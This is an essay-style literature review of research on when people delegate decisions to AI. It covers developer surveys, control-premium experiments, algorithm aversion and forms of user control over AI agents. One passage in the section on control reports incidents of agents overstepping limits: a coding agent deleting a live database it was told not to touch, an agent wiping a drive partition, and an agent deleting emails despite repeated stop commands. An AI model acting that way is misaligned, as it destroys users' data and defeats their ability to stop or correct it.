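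Choudhuri and colleagues conclude that the two boundaries depend on different feelings about the work, but the table supports this less well than it seems to. The ratios for accountability are 0.82 and 0.91, and their intervals overlap so much that accountability may matter equally at both boundaries. The same is true of identity. The problem is clearest for experience with AI, where the two ratios are almost identical but only one is significant. Demand is the most likely to matter at only one boundary, since its ratio is close to 1 for producing the work and clearly above 1 for giving up approval, though even there the intervals overlap slightly.

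How valuable developers considered a task predicted nothing at either boundary, perhaps because the ratings hardly varied. For 18 of the 20 tasks, more than 80 per cent of developers agreed that the task was valuable. These ratings appear in an earlier paper, *AI Where It Matters* (Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues, 2025), which covers 860 Microsoft developers. The two papers report the same numbers of invitations, replies and exclusions, so they almost certainly use the same survey, from July 2025.

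The earlier paper also contains a result that seems to contradict the later one. Developers rated how open they were to AI support on each task and how often they used it. The more accountable they felt, the more they used AI and the more open they were to it, though the link with openness appeared only among developers who were keen on new technology. When they identified more with a task, they were less open to support but used AI more. The two papers' findings on accountability are compatible if developers who have to answer for a bug want AI to check their work but still want to write the code themselves. A survey that asks only whether people want AI's help with a task may therefore find the most enthusiasm among people who would refuse to let AI do it.

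Product managers reason in similar ways. Ulloa, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI*, surveyed 885 of them at Microsoft and interviewed 15. Many held back tasks they saw as part of who they were or would have to answer for. One, a former journalist who wrote without AI, explained, "I value my own voice". Some delegated work despite being accountable for it. One had handed over a newsletter that still went out under their own name, and said of the AI, "it's now responsible but I am still accountable".

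### How large the effects are

Odds ratios are easy to overestimate. To check their main results, Choudhuri and colleagues divided all the answers into those that stopped at or below approval and those that went beyond it, and found an odds ratio of 0.85 for identity. Since 26 per cent of answers went beyond approval, the starting odds are 26 to 74, or about 0.35. Multiplying by 0.85 gives 0.30, which corresponds to 23 per cent. So if developers identified with a task a good deal more than average, about 23 in 100 would give up required approval instead of 26.

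Other factors in the same check had larger effects. Starting from 26 per cent again, the ratio of 1.41 for risk tolerance would raise the share to about 33 per cent, while the ratio of 0.40 for design and planning, compared with development, would lower it to about 12 per cent. These shares are only illustrations, because the ratios compare answers from people with the same general attitude to AI, and the shift across a mixed group would be somewhat smaller. The shares still suggest that the type of work matters more than how a developer feels about a particular task, although the two overlap. Developers identify strongly with system design, for instance, so the figure for design and planning may include some of the effect of identity.

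All the factors that Choudhuri and colleagues measured, including the type of work, together account for 7 per cent of the variation in accepted automation. The figure rises to 49 per cent when the model also allows for each developer's personal tendency to accept more or less. Some developers consistently accept more automation than others, and the survey questions explain very little of why. One possible reason is trust in AI, which was a good predictor of the answers that Wheeler and colleagues collected. A team's rules about sign-off could be another. Writing style may also account for some of the difference, because a developer who habitually adds "with my approval" will get the same label on every task.

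The same features were better predictors in the earlier paper, where the measured factors explained 25 per cent of the variation in both openness and use. That may be partly because developers reported openness and use on five-point scales, as they did when rating the tasks, and people who tend to give high ratings do so throughout. Either way, a manager who knows how an employee feels about a task still knows little about how much authority that employee would give AI, so it would be better to ask the employee.

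These associations do not establish causes, because the developers answered all the questions at the same time. People may keep the decision on a task because they identify with it, but they may also stop identifying with a task once they have handed it over. Experience with AI may make people more willing to delegate, or they may gain that experience because they already like delegating. The sample was also unusual, because the developers worked at Microsoft, which sells AI tools and encourages its staff to use them. Those who wrote full answers may also have had stronger views than the rest. An experiment could settle some of these questions, for example by telling randomly chosen developers that their names will appear on the finished work.

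### When the decision goes with the labour

The result for demand matters most for people who want to delegate an analysis and keep the decision. They usually delegate the analysis because it is laborious, and demand was the only one of the four task features associated with more willingness to give up approval. The effect is modest, since an odds ratio of 1.20 would raise the share from the same starting point of 26 per cent to about 30. But it works against keeping the decision, because reviewing an analysis is laborious too. One developer who loved to code accepted full automation, explaining that "there is simply too much work to do".

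The credit analyst from the earlier example might hand over the accounts because reading them takes all afternoon. To check how the AI treated the sale of the warehouse, she would have to read a good part of them herself. Her reason for delegating the analysis is therefore also a reason to accept the 3 per cent estimate unchecked, and once she has accepted it, approving the proposed limit of €400,000 looks like a formality.

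In the survey published by Choudhuri and colleagues in 2025, a demanding task is one that takes mental effort rather than one that is tedious, and people keep plenty of work that takes effort. System design was demanding for 91 per cent of developers, more than for any other task, and 91 per cent also identified with it. Documentation was demanding for 79 per cent, but only 31 per cent identified with it. Developers mostly limited AI to suggestions on design, but were comfortable letting it write documentation for their approval. People are probably most tempted to hand over the decision when a task is hard work and they have no attachment to it. Attachment to data analysis may vary, since a statistician may regard it as her profession and a sales manager may regard it as an obstacle.

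Workers also seem to accept more automation of tasks they find pointless. In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) had 202 US workers rate how pointless their tasks felt, covering 171 tasks in all, with questions based on the anthropologist David Graeber's theory of "bullshit jobs". When a task scored one standard deviation higher on pointlessness, workers' desire for automation was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale, and their rating of how much human involvement it needed was 0.22 points lower. For such tasks, they also cared more about the AI being fast and simple and less about it explaining its work. But someone who approves a result without having done the work needs those explanations to check it.

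A worker's boredom with a task is poor evidence of how much depends on it. Ghia and colleagues regard tasks that feel pointless as natural candidates for delegation, but some of their own examples suggest more caution. The tasks that scored high include "Process loan applications" and preparing and reviewing legal documents. Processing a loan application may be routine for the clerk, but it can determine whether the applicant gets the money. Ghia and colleagues do acknowledge that a task that feels pointless can still serve a purpose such as compliance.

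Choudhuri and colleagues recommend that employers hand repetitive toil to AI and protect difficult work that builds judgement. A workload measure that counts only volume doesn't distinguish between them, so a team with a deadline will offload both. The advice is sensible, but the same task can belong to either category. Reading company accounts may be toil for an analyst with twenty years' experience, but it teaches a trainee what a doctored balance sheet looks like.

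### Using AI and giving it authority

In *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption*, Reich, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who fear losing control avoid AI altogether. They studied 2,257 employees of a single organisation, most of them analysts, consultants and managers. They compared each person's AI use (whether they used it, how often and for how long) with four features of their job and four worries about AI.

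Employees were more likely to use AI if their jobs required varied skills (odds ratio 1.37) or gave them more freedom in how they worked (1.22). Those who felt that AI reduced their control over their own work were also slightly more likely to use it (1.12), but this result only just reached statistical significance, and the feeling had no clear relation to how often people used AI or how long they had been using it. Together, all eight factors predicted adoption only weakly.

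Reich and colleagues suggest that some people use AI because their employer expects it, even though they feel a loss of control. In the survey by Ulloa and colleagues, one in four of those who managed other product managers cited pressure from leadership to increase adoption. Frequent use could also cause the worry about losing control, since people who use AI every day have more chances to notice that it is changing how they work. The worry was mild, averaging between 2.1 and 2.4 out of 5 at every level of seniority, so the result may not hold for people who feel it strongly.

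This result can be consistent with the developers' reluctance to give up decisions, because people can adopt AI without giving it authority. An employee who worries about control can use AI every day for suggestions and approve everything herself. Adoption figures don't distinguish her from a colleague who lets AI send letters to customers without reading them first.

Whether people used AI was unrelated to how important their work was, which Reich and colleagues call task significance. But employees with more significant jobs had been using AI for slightly less time, on a scale from under a month to over two years. The simpler explanation is that they started later. Reich and colleagues think they may use AI more selectively because they hesitate to delegate judgement. That would fit the findings on accountability, but the question only measured how long people had been using AI. Those who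 had used it longest also reported the most new tasks and responsibilities because of AI, which could well be a result of using it.

### The tasks people enjoy and the tasks AI can reach

Workers' preferences matter less if AI is mainly suited to the tasks they would rather keep. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, using the same 202 workers and 171 tasks as Ghia and colleagues. The workers rated each task on what it involved and meant to them, such as whether it made them happy or helped them build relationships. The researchers then used a language model to extend the ratings to 10,131 tasks. They estimated each task's exposure to AI with an index based on patents, and compared highly exposed tasks, which present or near-future systems could plausibly do or speed up a lot, with less exposed ones.

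The more exposed tasks scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom in how to do the work. The less exposed ones involved more emotional awareness, personal contact and relationships. Ranjit and colleagues repeated the analysis with the human ratings alone and found the same pattern for six of the seven features that had differed, all except creativity. The creativity result therefore depends on the language model's ratings. Some differences may also be small, because the threshold for counting one was 0.1 points on a five-point scale.

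These results agree with those for developers on work with people. Developers often wanted no AI at all in mentoring or sensitive conversations with clients, and one said, "Relationships are important". For now, AI seems less suited to much of the work that people least want to give it.

The conflict is over enjoyable work that a person can do alone. Developers who identified with a task were less willing to give up the decision, and Wheeler and colleagues found that people wanted less automation where they feared losing fulfilment. Workers would rather hand over tasks that feel pointless. Yet by Ranjit and colleagues' measure, AI is better suited to tasks that offer happiness and freedom. Workers may not want to hand over the tasks that suit AI, but suitability matters because, as Ranjit and colleagues point out, managers, vendors and technical teams usually choose what to automate. Workers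 can keep a task they value only if someone asks what they want or they have enough influence to refuse.

Choudhuri and colleagues advise employers to define a role by the judgement it requires rather than by the tasks AI can't yet do, because each new model takes over some of those tasks. Their survey did not test this advice, but it did ask developers why they wanted to keep certain work. Some wanted to go on writing code because they enjoyed it, a reason that would still apply if AI improved. Others kept system design because they thought AI lacked the domain knowledge and long-term vision for it, a reason that might not. They answered in July 2025 and may have changed their minds since.

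## Experiments on the value of having a say

Some software developers keep work because they think AI would do it badly, and others because they enjoy it. Economists draw a similar distinction between the reasons a person may keep a decision. Keeping it has instrumental value if she expects to decide better than anyone she could give it to, and intrinsic value if she values deciding for its own sake.

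Asking people why they want to decide doesn't show very well whether they value the choice itself or think they would choose better, because someone who simply likes to decide can always say that she knows the case best. In experiments, researchers instead offer people a delegate who would probably do better and measure how much they will give up to decide anyway.

### How to measure a control premium

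Suppose that a person wins €10 for a correct decision, whether she or a delegate makes it, and that she has a 60 per cent chance of deciding correctly. Deciding herself is then worth €6.00 on average. If she cared only about money, she would delegate to anyone with a better chance than 60 per cent. But she delegates only if the delegate's chance is at least 72 per cent, which makes delegating worth €7.20. The €1.20 difference is her control premium, the expected gain that a person gives up to decide personally, and it equals 20 per cent of the €6.00.

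The calculation assumes that she knows her chances. If she believes her chance is 66 per cent, she expects €6.60 from deciding, and overconfidence accounts for half of the €1.20. Her premium is then only €0.60, or about 9 per cent of what she expects. Researchers who don't take people's beliefs into account will therefore count overconfidence as a preference for control.

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, avoided this by asking about beliefs first. Their working paper (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2012) describes the design. Participants, mostly students at the University of Delaware, previewed two logic quizzes, one that they would take themselves and one that an anonymous partner would take. They estimated the chance of a correct answer to each question. Then they made ten choices between two bets. One bet paid $20 if they answered a particular question correctly,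 and the other paid $20 if the partner answered a different question correctly. The screen showed only their two earlier estimates, so a participant who had given herself a 60 per cent chance and her partner a 70 per cent chance could see that the partner was the better bet.

Participants bet on themselves in 64.9 per cent of the choices, although by their own estimates they should have done so in only 56.4 per cent. Owens and colleagues put the average premium at 8 to 15 per cent of what people could expect to earn from the bets, but it varied widely between participants. In the working paper, the most common premium was zero, more than a quarter of participants paid a positive one, and some preferred to depend on their partner.

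The true premium may be higher, because few people like to contradict an estimate they have just written down. Another group, who made no estimates and saw the actual questions when they chose, bet on themselves significantly more often, but without estimates there is no way to tell how much of that was overconfidence.

Betting on your own quiz answer is also quite different from holding authority at work. The experiment in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) comes closer. Whoever held the decision right chose a project and how much effort to put into it, and these choices also affected another person. The researchers compared the payoffs people required before they would give up this right with how much the same people valued the resulting payoffs as plain gambles, with nothing left to decide. If someone delegates only when the payoffs are worth more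 to her than those she would get by keeping the right, the difference is what the right itself is worth to her. The large majority valued the right beyond any practical benefit.

### Paying to choose between two shapes

The experiment in *The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) gave people almost no practical reason to make their own decisions. Fifty people, average age 25, chose between pairs of coloured shapes. In half of the rounds, the right shape won £10 and the wrong one won nothing. In the other half, the right shape lost nothing and the wrong one lost £10. No rule determined which shape was right, so everybody succeeded half of the time. After 120 rounds, participants could let an algorithm choose for them. Each later round had a different algorithm, and the screen showed its success rate and fee.

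A participant who guessed could expect to win £5 in the rounds with a prize, so any algorithm worth more than that after its fee was a good deal. The researchers made the algorithm a good deal in half of the rounds, but participants delegated in only 29 per cent of rounds. They refused 47 per cent of the good offers. They accepted 5 per cent of the bad ones, so they were paying attention to the numbers.

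The average participant was as willing to delegate as to choose only when the algorithm was worth £8.15, a premium of £3.15. Participants thought they picked the right shape about 57 per cent of the time, and correcting for this belief reduces the premium to £2.50. In the rounds with losses, the corrected premium was £3.53, not significantly different.

The premium of £2.50 is about 44 per cent of what the average participant believed a guess was worth, several times the figure that Owens and colleagues found. The fee may be one reason, because participants who refused to delegate also avoided paying for advice, and some may have cared more about avoiding the fee than about choosing for themselves. The premium describes the point at which people would switch, not their overall loss, which was about £0.70 a round compared with perfect delegation.

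Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that people knew they were losing money. At the end, they asked participants how well they had delegated, and the answers were close to the truth on average. But an average can be accurate when individuals are wrong in opposite directions, and each person's answer was only loosely related to how well that person had done. The correlation (1 would be a perfect match) was 0.38 in the rounds with losses and 0.27 in the rounds with gains. Some participants probably lost money knowingly, but the evidence is too weak to say that most did.

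People may also want to choose without being happier for having chosen. DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues (2020) found in *Procedural and economic utilities in consequentialist choice* that people who had a choice were more satisfied with their gains, but no more satisfied with their losses. A worker who insists on making a decision that is likely to turn out badly may get little comfort from having made it herself.

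### Some people would pay not to choose

All of these designs leave some room for practical motives, because the delegate might pick something that the person likes less. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026) removed these motives in *Choosing (not) to choose*. Each participant first made ten choices between two lotteries, while the researchers adjusted the top prize of one until she liked both equally. Then she could pay to pick one of the two herself or let another participant pick for her. Since she didn't mind which lottery she got, she had no practical reason to pay.

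Among 1,422 people recruited online, the average premium was 5 per cent of what the lottery was worth. Of these people, 53.8 per cent would pay to choose, giving up an average of 14 per cent, and 27.1 per cent would pay to have somebody else choose, giving up an average of 9 per cent. The other 19.1 per cent would pay nothing either way.

An average premium of 5 per cent is small. The person with a 60 per cent chance of winning €10 would delegate once the delegate's chance reached 63 per cent. If workers' preferences are similar, a pure taste for deciding can't account for most of their reluctance to hand decisions to an AI system that does much better than they do. They must also doubt that it does better, or worry about being held responsible for the result. But the comparison is rough, because choosing a lottery doesn't affect anyone's profession or reputation, and the taste for deciding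 may be much stronger for decisions that do.

The 27.1 per cent matter for the design of approval steps because an employer who gives everyone the final say will burden some people with decisions they would rather avoid. These people may well approve whatever the system proposes.

### When the delegate is a machine

Research on machines began with a different question, whether people trust a formula's forecasts as much as a person's. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people often chose a human forecaster after seeing an algorithm make mistakes, even if they had also seen it outperform the human. Participants lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake. The paper's title has become the usual name for this reluctance. Most participants who had not seen the algorithm's results were happy to use it, so the aversion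 was to an algorithm they knew to be imperfect. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, instead report a tendency to prefer algorithmic to human judgement.

Neither finding shows whether people mind giving a decision to a machine more than giving it to another person. Candrian and Scherer (2022), in *Rise of the machines*, compared the two in three studies and found that people preferred to delegate to AI, especially when the decision could lead to losses. Explaining how the delegate worked made participants more willing to delegate to a person but not to AI. One possible reason is that another person might be careless or selfish with the decision, a social risk that people may not associate with software.

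*Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports two laboratory experiments with real payments, one on hiring and one on forecasting. Each participant could delegate to an AI agent and, separately, to a person. Participants delegated too little to both, even when they knew that both performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf infer that people's apparent distrust of algorithms may largely be a preference for making decisions themselves.

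The lottery experiment had a similar result. When Freundt and colleagues replaced the other participant with a coin toss, the average premium fell by half, though 46.7 per cent of people would still pay to choose. People may therefore pay partly to avoid having another person choose for them. That motive is absent when a machine chooses, but the others remain. In the experiment with the coloured shapes, the delegates were algorithms, and people still gave up a great deal to avoid them.

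This helps explain why people can seem more hostile to AI decisions in surveys than in experiments. Most of the Swiss respondents described earlier wanted a person to make decisions about loans and prisoners, but they were members of the public judging how others should decide. People who have to make such decisions themselves may see things differently.

In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) ran two experiments in which 5,639 people faced a real moral decision. Participants chose between two donations: $5 for a mosquito net for one child, or $7 for vitamin supplements for seven children. The researchers carried out the donation for one participant in ten. Each participant could delegate the choice, some to another participant and others to an AI system. Those who could delegate to the AI did so significantly more often than those who could delegate to a person.

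Participants knew almost nothing about how the AI would choose, yet they rated its moral abilities more highly when they could delegate to it, particularly if the donation was real. Hüholt and Szech suggest that people wanted to shift the responsibility and adjusted their opinion of the AI to justify doing so. If that is right, a manager's confidence in a system that selects people for redundancy is poor evidence that the system is good, since her confidence may come from wanting someone or something else to make the choice.

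People also seem to distinguish between calculating and choosing by personal taste. TWI Kreuzlingen's *Trust in interactions with AI systems* describes lottery experiments in which most people readily delegated to an algorithm that picked the lottery with the highest expected value. Clearly fewer would use an algorithm that tried to match their own choice. This fits with a willingness to delegate analysis but keep decisions that depend on personal preferences, although the first algorithm both did the calculation and made the choice.

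One set of experiments explicitly offered people the final say. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, asked 211 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine investing a tenth of their monthly income with the help of a human expert or an algorithm. The expert or algorithm either gave advice and waited for permission to transfer the money, or decided and transferred it automatically, and promised a return of 3 or 21 per cent. On average across all the combinations, people showed no clear preference between the human and the algorithm.

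Across three such experiments, with 841 people and scenarios from investment and dating, Schaap and colleagues found that people valued both the final say and better results, but how much they valued each depended on the context. They would give up the final say for a large enough gain. The choices were hypothetical, though, and it is easier to give up control of imaginary savings than of real ones.

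### Letting people adjust a forecast

If people will give up some accuracy to have a say, a designer might persuade them to use a good system by giving them a small say in its output. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tried this with a statistical model that predicted how high-school students would do on a maths test. In the first of three studies, 288 people estimated the percentile ranks of 20 real students from nine facts about each. They could earn up to $5 extra for accuracy. They knew that the model used the same nine facts and was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

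The researchers divided them into four groups with different rules:

- The first group could use either the model's forecasts, without any changes, or their own.
- The second had the same choice, but could move each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles.
- The third had the same choice, but could replace 10 of the model's 20 forecasts with their own.
- The fourth saw every forecast and could make as much or as little use of it as they liked.

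People were considerably more likely to choose the model when they could change its forecasts, which improved their results. In the second study, the size of the permitted change made little difference to how many people chose the model. In the third, people who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied, more likely to think the algorithm was superior and more likely to choose it again. They were about as satisfied with small adjustments as with unlimited ones. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome rather than as much as possible.

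In an additional study, the effect also appeared with human forecasts. People were more willing to use the forecasts of an earlier participant, who was not an expert, if they could modify them.

Later work gives the idea mixed support. *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control* (Zysk, Markus and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2023 experiment by Westphal and colleagues, people who could adjust a system's recommendations trusted it more and followed it more often. The paper's own experiment, on hiring, let some participants set an AI system's priorities beforehand. These participants used its advice more, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

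### Better decisions or only more use

The improvement in accuracy that Dietvorst and colleagues found comes from people using the model who would otherwise have ignored it. It does not mean that people improved the model, and the researchers cite earlier work showing that when people adjust algorithmic forecasts, they often make the forecasts worse.

Some invented numbers show how this can work. Suppose that people are off by 25 percentiles when they forecast alone, and by 19 when they adjust a model that is off by 17.5. If 30 people in 100 accept a model that they can't change and 70 accept one that they can, allowing changes reduces the average error from about 22.8 to 20.8. The 30 who would have accepted the fixed model do slightly worse, but the 40 who use the model only because they can change it do much better. Making everybody use the model unchanged would be the most accurate, with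 an error of 17.5.

Giving users a small say is therefore a useful compromise when the system is better than they are and they are free to ignore it. It does harm when the system is worse, because it makes them just as willing to rely on it. Users can't depend on their opinion of the system to protect them, since being able to adjust the forecasts also made participants think more highly of an algorithm that was no better than before.

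The experiment also put human judgement at a disadvantage because the model had all the information that the participants had. At work, people often know something that isn't in the file. Restricting how far they can adjust a proposal limits the damage they can do to a good one, but it can also prevent them from correcting a bad one. For example, if a bank lets a credit analyst change a proposed credit limit by up to 10 per cent and the system proposes €400,000, she can't go below €360,000, even if she finds that the sale of a warehouse has inflated the company's income and that €250,000 would be right.

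The third group's rule, which let people overrule half of the forecasts completely, would suit her better because she could leave the routine cases alone and make large corrections to a few. She would still have to recognise which proposals were wrong.

Easy correction can also hide how poor a system is. *Automation Accuracy Is Good, but High Controllability May Be Better* reports an online experiment in which 750 participants did a game-like task, either relying on automation or working by hand. The researchers varied how accurate the automation was and how easily people could correct its results. When correction was easy, people were just as satisfied even if the automation was very inaccurate. Overall, they strongly preferred manual control, even though it was much slower and even when the manual controls were very poor.

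A company that judges an AI tool by user satisfaction could therefore keep a bad one for years, as long as its staff can fix the results. The time they spend on corrections would be a better measure. A similar preference at work might lead people to redo tasks that the software had already done well. However, the game is a limited guide to data analysis, because people can't correct a wrong estimate of default risk if it looks exactly like a right one.

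People may also use a system more because somebody else has checked it. In the hiring experiment by Zysk and colleagues, 181 participants played a team leader who rated how well three fictional applicants fitted a job. After each rating, they saw a recommendation that appeared to come from an AI system, and could then revise their rating. The researchers had written the recommendations in advance.

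They measured the "weight of advice", which is the change in a person's rating divided by the distance between the first rating and the advice. If someone first gives an applicant 50 points, sees a recommendation of 80 and settles on 60, she has moved 10 of the 30 points toward the advice, a weight of 0.33. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely.

| What the researchers told participants | Average weight of advice |
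|---|---|
| The recommendation comes from an AI system | 0.06 |
| It comes from an AI system whose priorities you can set | 0.30 |
| It comes from a colleague who used the AI system | 0.25 |
| It comes from an AI system, and an experienced colleague has verified it | 0.33 |

Only the last group differed significantly from the first. This doesn't show that verification works better than setting the priorities, because the averages for those two groups are almost the same. The priorities also had no effect on the recommendations, which may have made that form of control less convincing. The statistical results call for some caution, since the figures reported for the main test imply 187 participants rather than 181.

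All four groups had the final say on every applicant, and the group with no other control hardly used the advice. Having the final say may make people willing to work with an AI system without making them use its advice. Participants had also committed to a rating before they saw the advice, and Zysk and colleagues point out that people follow recommendations much more closely when they see them first.

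The experiment measured only people's use of the recommendations. The recommendations were scripted in the same way for everyone, and no colleague had checked them, so a sentence about verification was enough to increase their influence. An employer could get the same effect by announcing a check that nobody carries out. To find out whether verification or a small say improves decisions, an experiment would have to include some bad recommendations and count how many of them people reject.

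## What control means to people who are not AI experts

Having the final say is one way to control an AI system. People who use such systems at work may also want to tell them what to look at, fix their mistakes or switch them off, and each of these happens at a different time. Suppose that an office manager has an AI agent go through a year of travel expenses to look for savings. She could control it in four ways:

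- **Setting preferences beforehand:** before it starts, she tells it to treat visits to clients as essential.
- **Adding information or steering during the work:** halfway through, she tells it that the Lisbon office closed in June, so the drop in flights there isn't a saving.
- **Correcting or undoing afterwards:** she moves a trip that it filed under "training" to "sales", or restores the spreadsheet that it rearranged.
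- **Stopping the system:** she halts it when it starts emailing colleagues to ask why they took taxis.

Having the final say doesn't guarantee any of these. Neither rejecting the finished report nor stopping the agent will recall the emails. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of public incidents with AI coding agents, treats noticing a problem, intervening and recovering as separate steps for this reason.

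A control can also fail when somebody tries to use it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 reported incidents in which AI systems failed the people who used or encountered them. In one, a company founder told Replit's coding agent to change nothing, but it deleted the company's live database. Wang and colleagues point out that a ban typed into a prompt is a request that the agent may not follow. In another incident, an agent deleted a Google Antigravity user's entire drive partition while clearing one project's temporary files. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

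Knowing about AI doesn't necessarily help people keep control of it. A director of alignment at Meta, whose job was AI safety, watched an agent called OpenClaw delete her emails and repeatedly told it to stop. It deleted more than 200 before she reached her computer and ended the program. These incidents come from public databases, so they are examples of how control can fail and don't measure how often it does.

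A non-expert may not be able to tell a request from a real limit. The office manager could type "don't open the medical receipts", or she could withhold access to the folder that contains them. Only withholding access would still work if the agent ignored or misread her instruction.

### What students said they wanted

Drzyzga (2026), in *Human and Artificial Intelligence*, asked 179 students on online degree courses what mattered to them in a system that uses personal data to make recommendations. The paper dates from a German conference in 2023. A network of 13 higher education institutions was developing a dashboard to give students forecasts and advice about their learning. The dashboard didn't exist yet, so the students answered about such systems in general.

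They rated six statements about explanations and six about controllability from 1 ("does not apply") to 5 ("completely applies"), or said they could not judge. Drzyzga did not sort the controllability statements by time, but five of them fit the division easily.

| What mattered to the student | When it applies | Median | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the system to personal interests | Beforehand | 4 | 175 |
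| Adding information that the system lacks | During | 4 | 169 |
| Asking follow-up questions | During | 4 | 174 |
| Directly influencing the result | Afterwards | 4 | 166 |
| Returning to the original state after changing settings | Afterwards | 4 | 173 |
| Getting a result that at least matches one's self-assessment | None | 3 | 153 |

The last statement differs from the others because it isn't really about control. A dashboard could satisfy it by telling all students what they already believed about themselves, which would be useless. The middling score may mean that students would accept a forecast that contradicted those beliefs, but 26 of them abstained, so the statement may have been unclear.

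None of the survey's statements is about stopping the system. That makes sense for recommendations, which a student can ignore, but the survey therefore doesn't cover a kind of control that matters a great deal with AI agents.

The survey measured importance rather than understanding, so a student could rate changing the settings as important without knowing what they do. Students could also rate everything as important, since nobody had to choose between, say, more control and less work. The medians were similar, but opinions varied widely. The only one of the 12 statements with a median of 5 was about getting an explanation of the criteria behind a result, so these students seem to have wanted explanations at least as much as control over settings. It is unknown whether office workers would say the same about data analysis.

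### What users believe about the system

People need some idea of what a system does before they can control it sensibly. Researchers call this idea a mental model, or a folk theory when people have put it together informally from experience and from what others tell them. Some users have no theory at all. When Eslami and colleagues studied 40 Facebook users, more than half didn't know that an algorithm selected the posts they saw, so they had no reason to look for settings that would change the selection.

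Using a system every day corrects some of people's mistakes about how it works, but not others. Tullio and colleagues (2007), in *How it works*, followed eight office workers for six weeks while they used a system that predicted whether their managers could be interrupted. The researchers compared the workers' explanations of the system with how it worked. By the end, the workers had dropped some of their misconceptions about what information it used, and they could describe simple ideas from machine learning in their own words. But the overall structure of their mental models had hardly changed.

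The study was small and the system was far simpler than today's AI agents, but it suggests that a company can't rely on experience alone to teach staff how a tool works. A worker can learn that the system ignores the manager's calendar and still be wrong about how it combines the information it does use.

A control that works as intended can still fail people who misunderstand what it does. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, cite earlier research in which some Facebook users wrongly believed that opting out of personalised advertising also stopped the company from tracking them online.

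People seem to form their theories about AI agents late. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) reports that people who tried two commercial agents, Operator and Manus, inferred what the agents did from the results because the systems gave few clear cues beforehand. They often didn't know what to expect when they sent an instruction, and some hesitated because they feared setting off a lot of unnecessary work. The paper calls this "prompt gambling". Other users wrote very detailed instructions at the start to keep the agent from going astray. They relied on the first kind of control, setting preferences beforehand, when they knew least about the system.

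The tasks were deliberately simple, and agents have improved considerably since then. But a more capable agent can do more between messages, so users who learn only from results may have more to work out.

### Control without understanding

Researchers disagree about how much people should understand about an AI model before they can control it. In their 2019 position paper, *You should not control what you do not understand*, Barbosa and Barbosa argue that users should first have some grasp of how the model behaves. They accept that people dislike being left out of decisions and want the chance to affect a result, even if they never use it. But they worry that developers will add controls to please users, who will then cause harm with them.

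People usually learn new software by trying things out, which works well if they can reverse their mistakes. Barbosa and Barbosa think it works badly for AI because a model's behaviour may be too complex or unpredictable to learn that way. Users also don't know what data the model learned from, so they can't tell which new cases it will handle poorly. The paper distinguishes control over outcomes from control over the model, which takes more understanding. The office manager needs to know very little to move a trip from "training" to "sales", but much more to change how the system recognises training. The paper argues for these points but doesn't test them in an experiment.

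In *Actionable AI*, Boulard, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could learn to steer an AI system without being told how it worked. They had 22 pairs of non-experts play a video game in which an AI model balanced a pole on a moving cart. The players had to get the cart to the right of the screen for blue gates and to the left for red ones. One player in each pair could influence the cart only by moving and resizing two circles. The other could see the gates and the score, and had to guide the first by talking. Each pair had 30 minutes, and the researchers didn't explain the cart or the circles.

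Fourteen of the 22 pairs did well by the researchers' standard, but that standard was generous. Six of the 14 averaged only one to three gates in a row before the pole fell or the cart left the screen, and even the easiest level had four gates. The other eight averaged more than three, and the best pair averaged more than 11.

It is also unclear how much the players contributed to this success. The circles started in a position that helped keep the cart on the screen. One pair passed 12 gates in a row before touching the circles, then never passed more than one in a row until their last attempt. All the weakest pairs did better on their first attempt than on later ones. The experiment had no group that left the circles alone throughout, so some pairs may have succeeded partly because they interfered very little.

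The players' theories about the circles were often wrong. A circle attracted the cart, which made the pole tip over, and the AI then drove the cart in the opposite direction to catch the pole. Several players thought the circle pushed the cart away, like a repelling magnet. This theory was wrong, but it still correctly predicted where the cart would go. Boulard and colleagues conclude that people need an idea they can work with, even if it isn't accurate.

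The players gained what understanding they had by using the controls, which is good evidence that understanding doesn't always have to come first. However, they could fail dozens of times without harm. Barbosa and Barbosa also think that people learn well when they can try things without fear of the consequences, so the two papers' conclusions differ less than their titles suggest. The main question is whether a particular job allows that kind of practice.

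### Why a game is easier than data analysis

Data analysis often doesn't allow this kind of trial and error. In the game, players saw the effect of a change almost at once, the cart moved only left and right, and they could see from a score how they were doing. If the office manager changes how the agent defines an unnecessary trip and the estimated savings rise from €40,000 to €55,000, she can see that the setting had an effect, but not which estimate is closer to the truth. Without a score, she may well choose the figure she expected or the one her boss would like.

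Many settings can also affect an analysis at once. If she changes the definition and the time period together, she won't know which of them moved the estimate. Boulard and colleagues warn that their game had a single dimension, and that it is harder to show people the effects of their actions in work such as medical diagnosis or with generative AI.

A wrong theory that happens to work is also riskier in an office than in a game. The players' theory of repelling circles would have failed as soon as the AI stopped correcting for the tipping pole, and they would have noticed within seconds. The manager might believe that the agent flags unusually expensive trips, because every trip it has flagged so far was expensive. If it actually flags trips outside the usual pattern, it will miss an expensive flight that somebody takes every week, and she will see no sign of the mistake on her screen.

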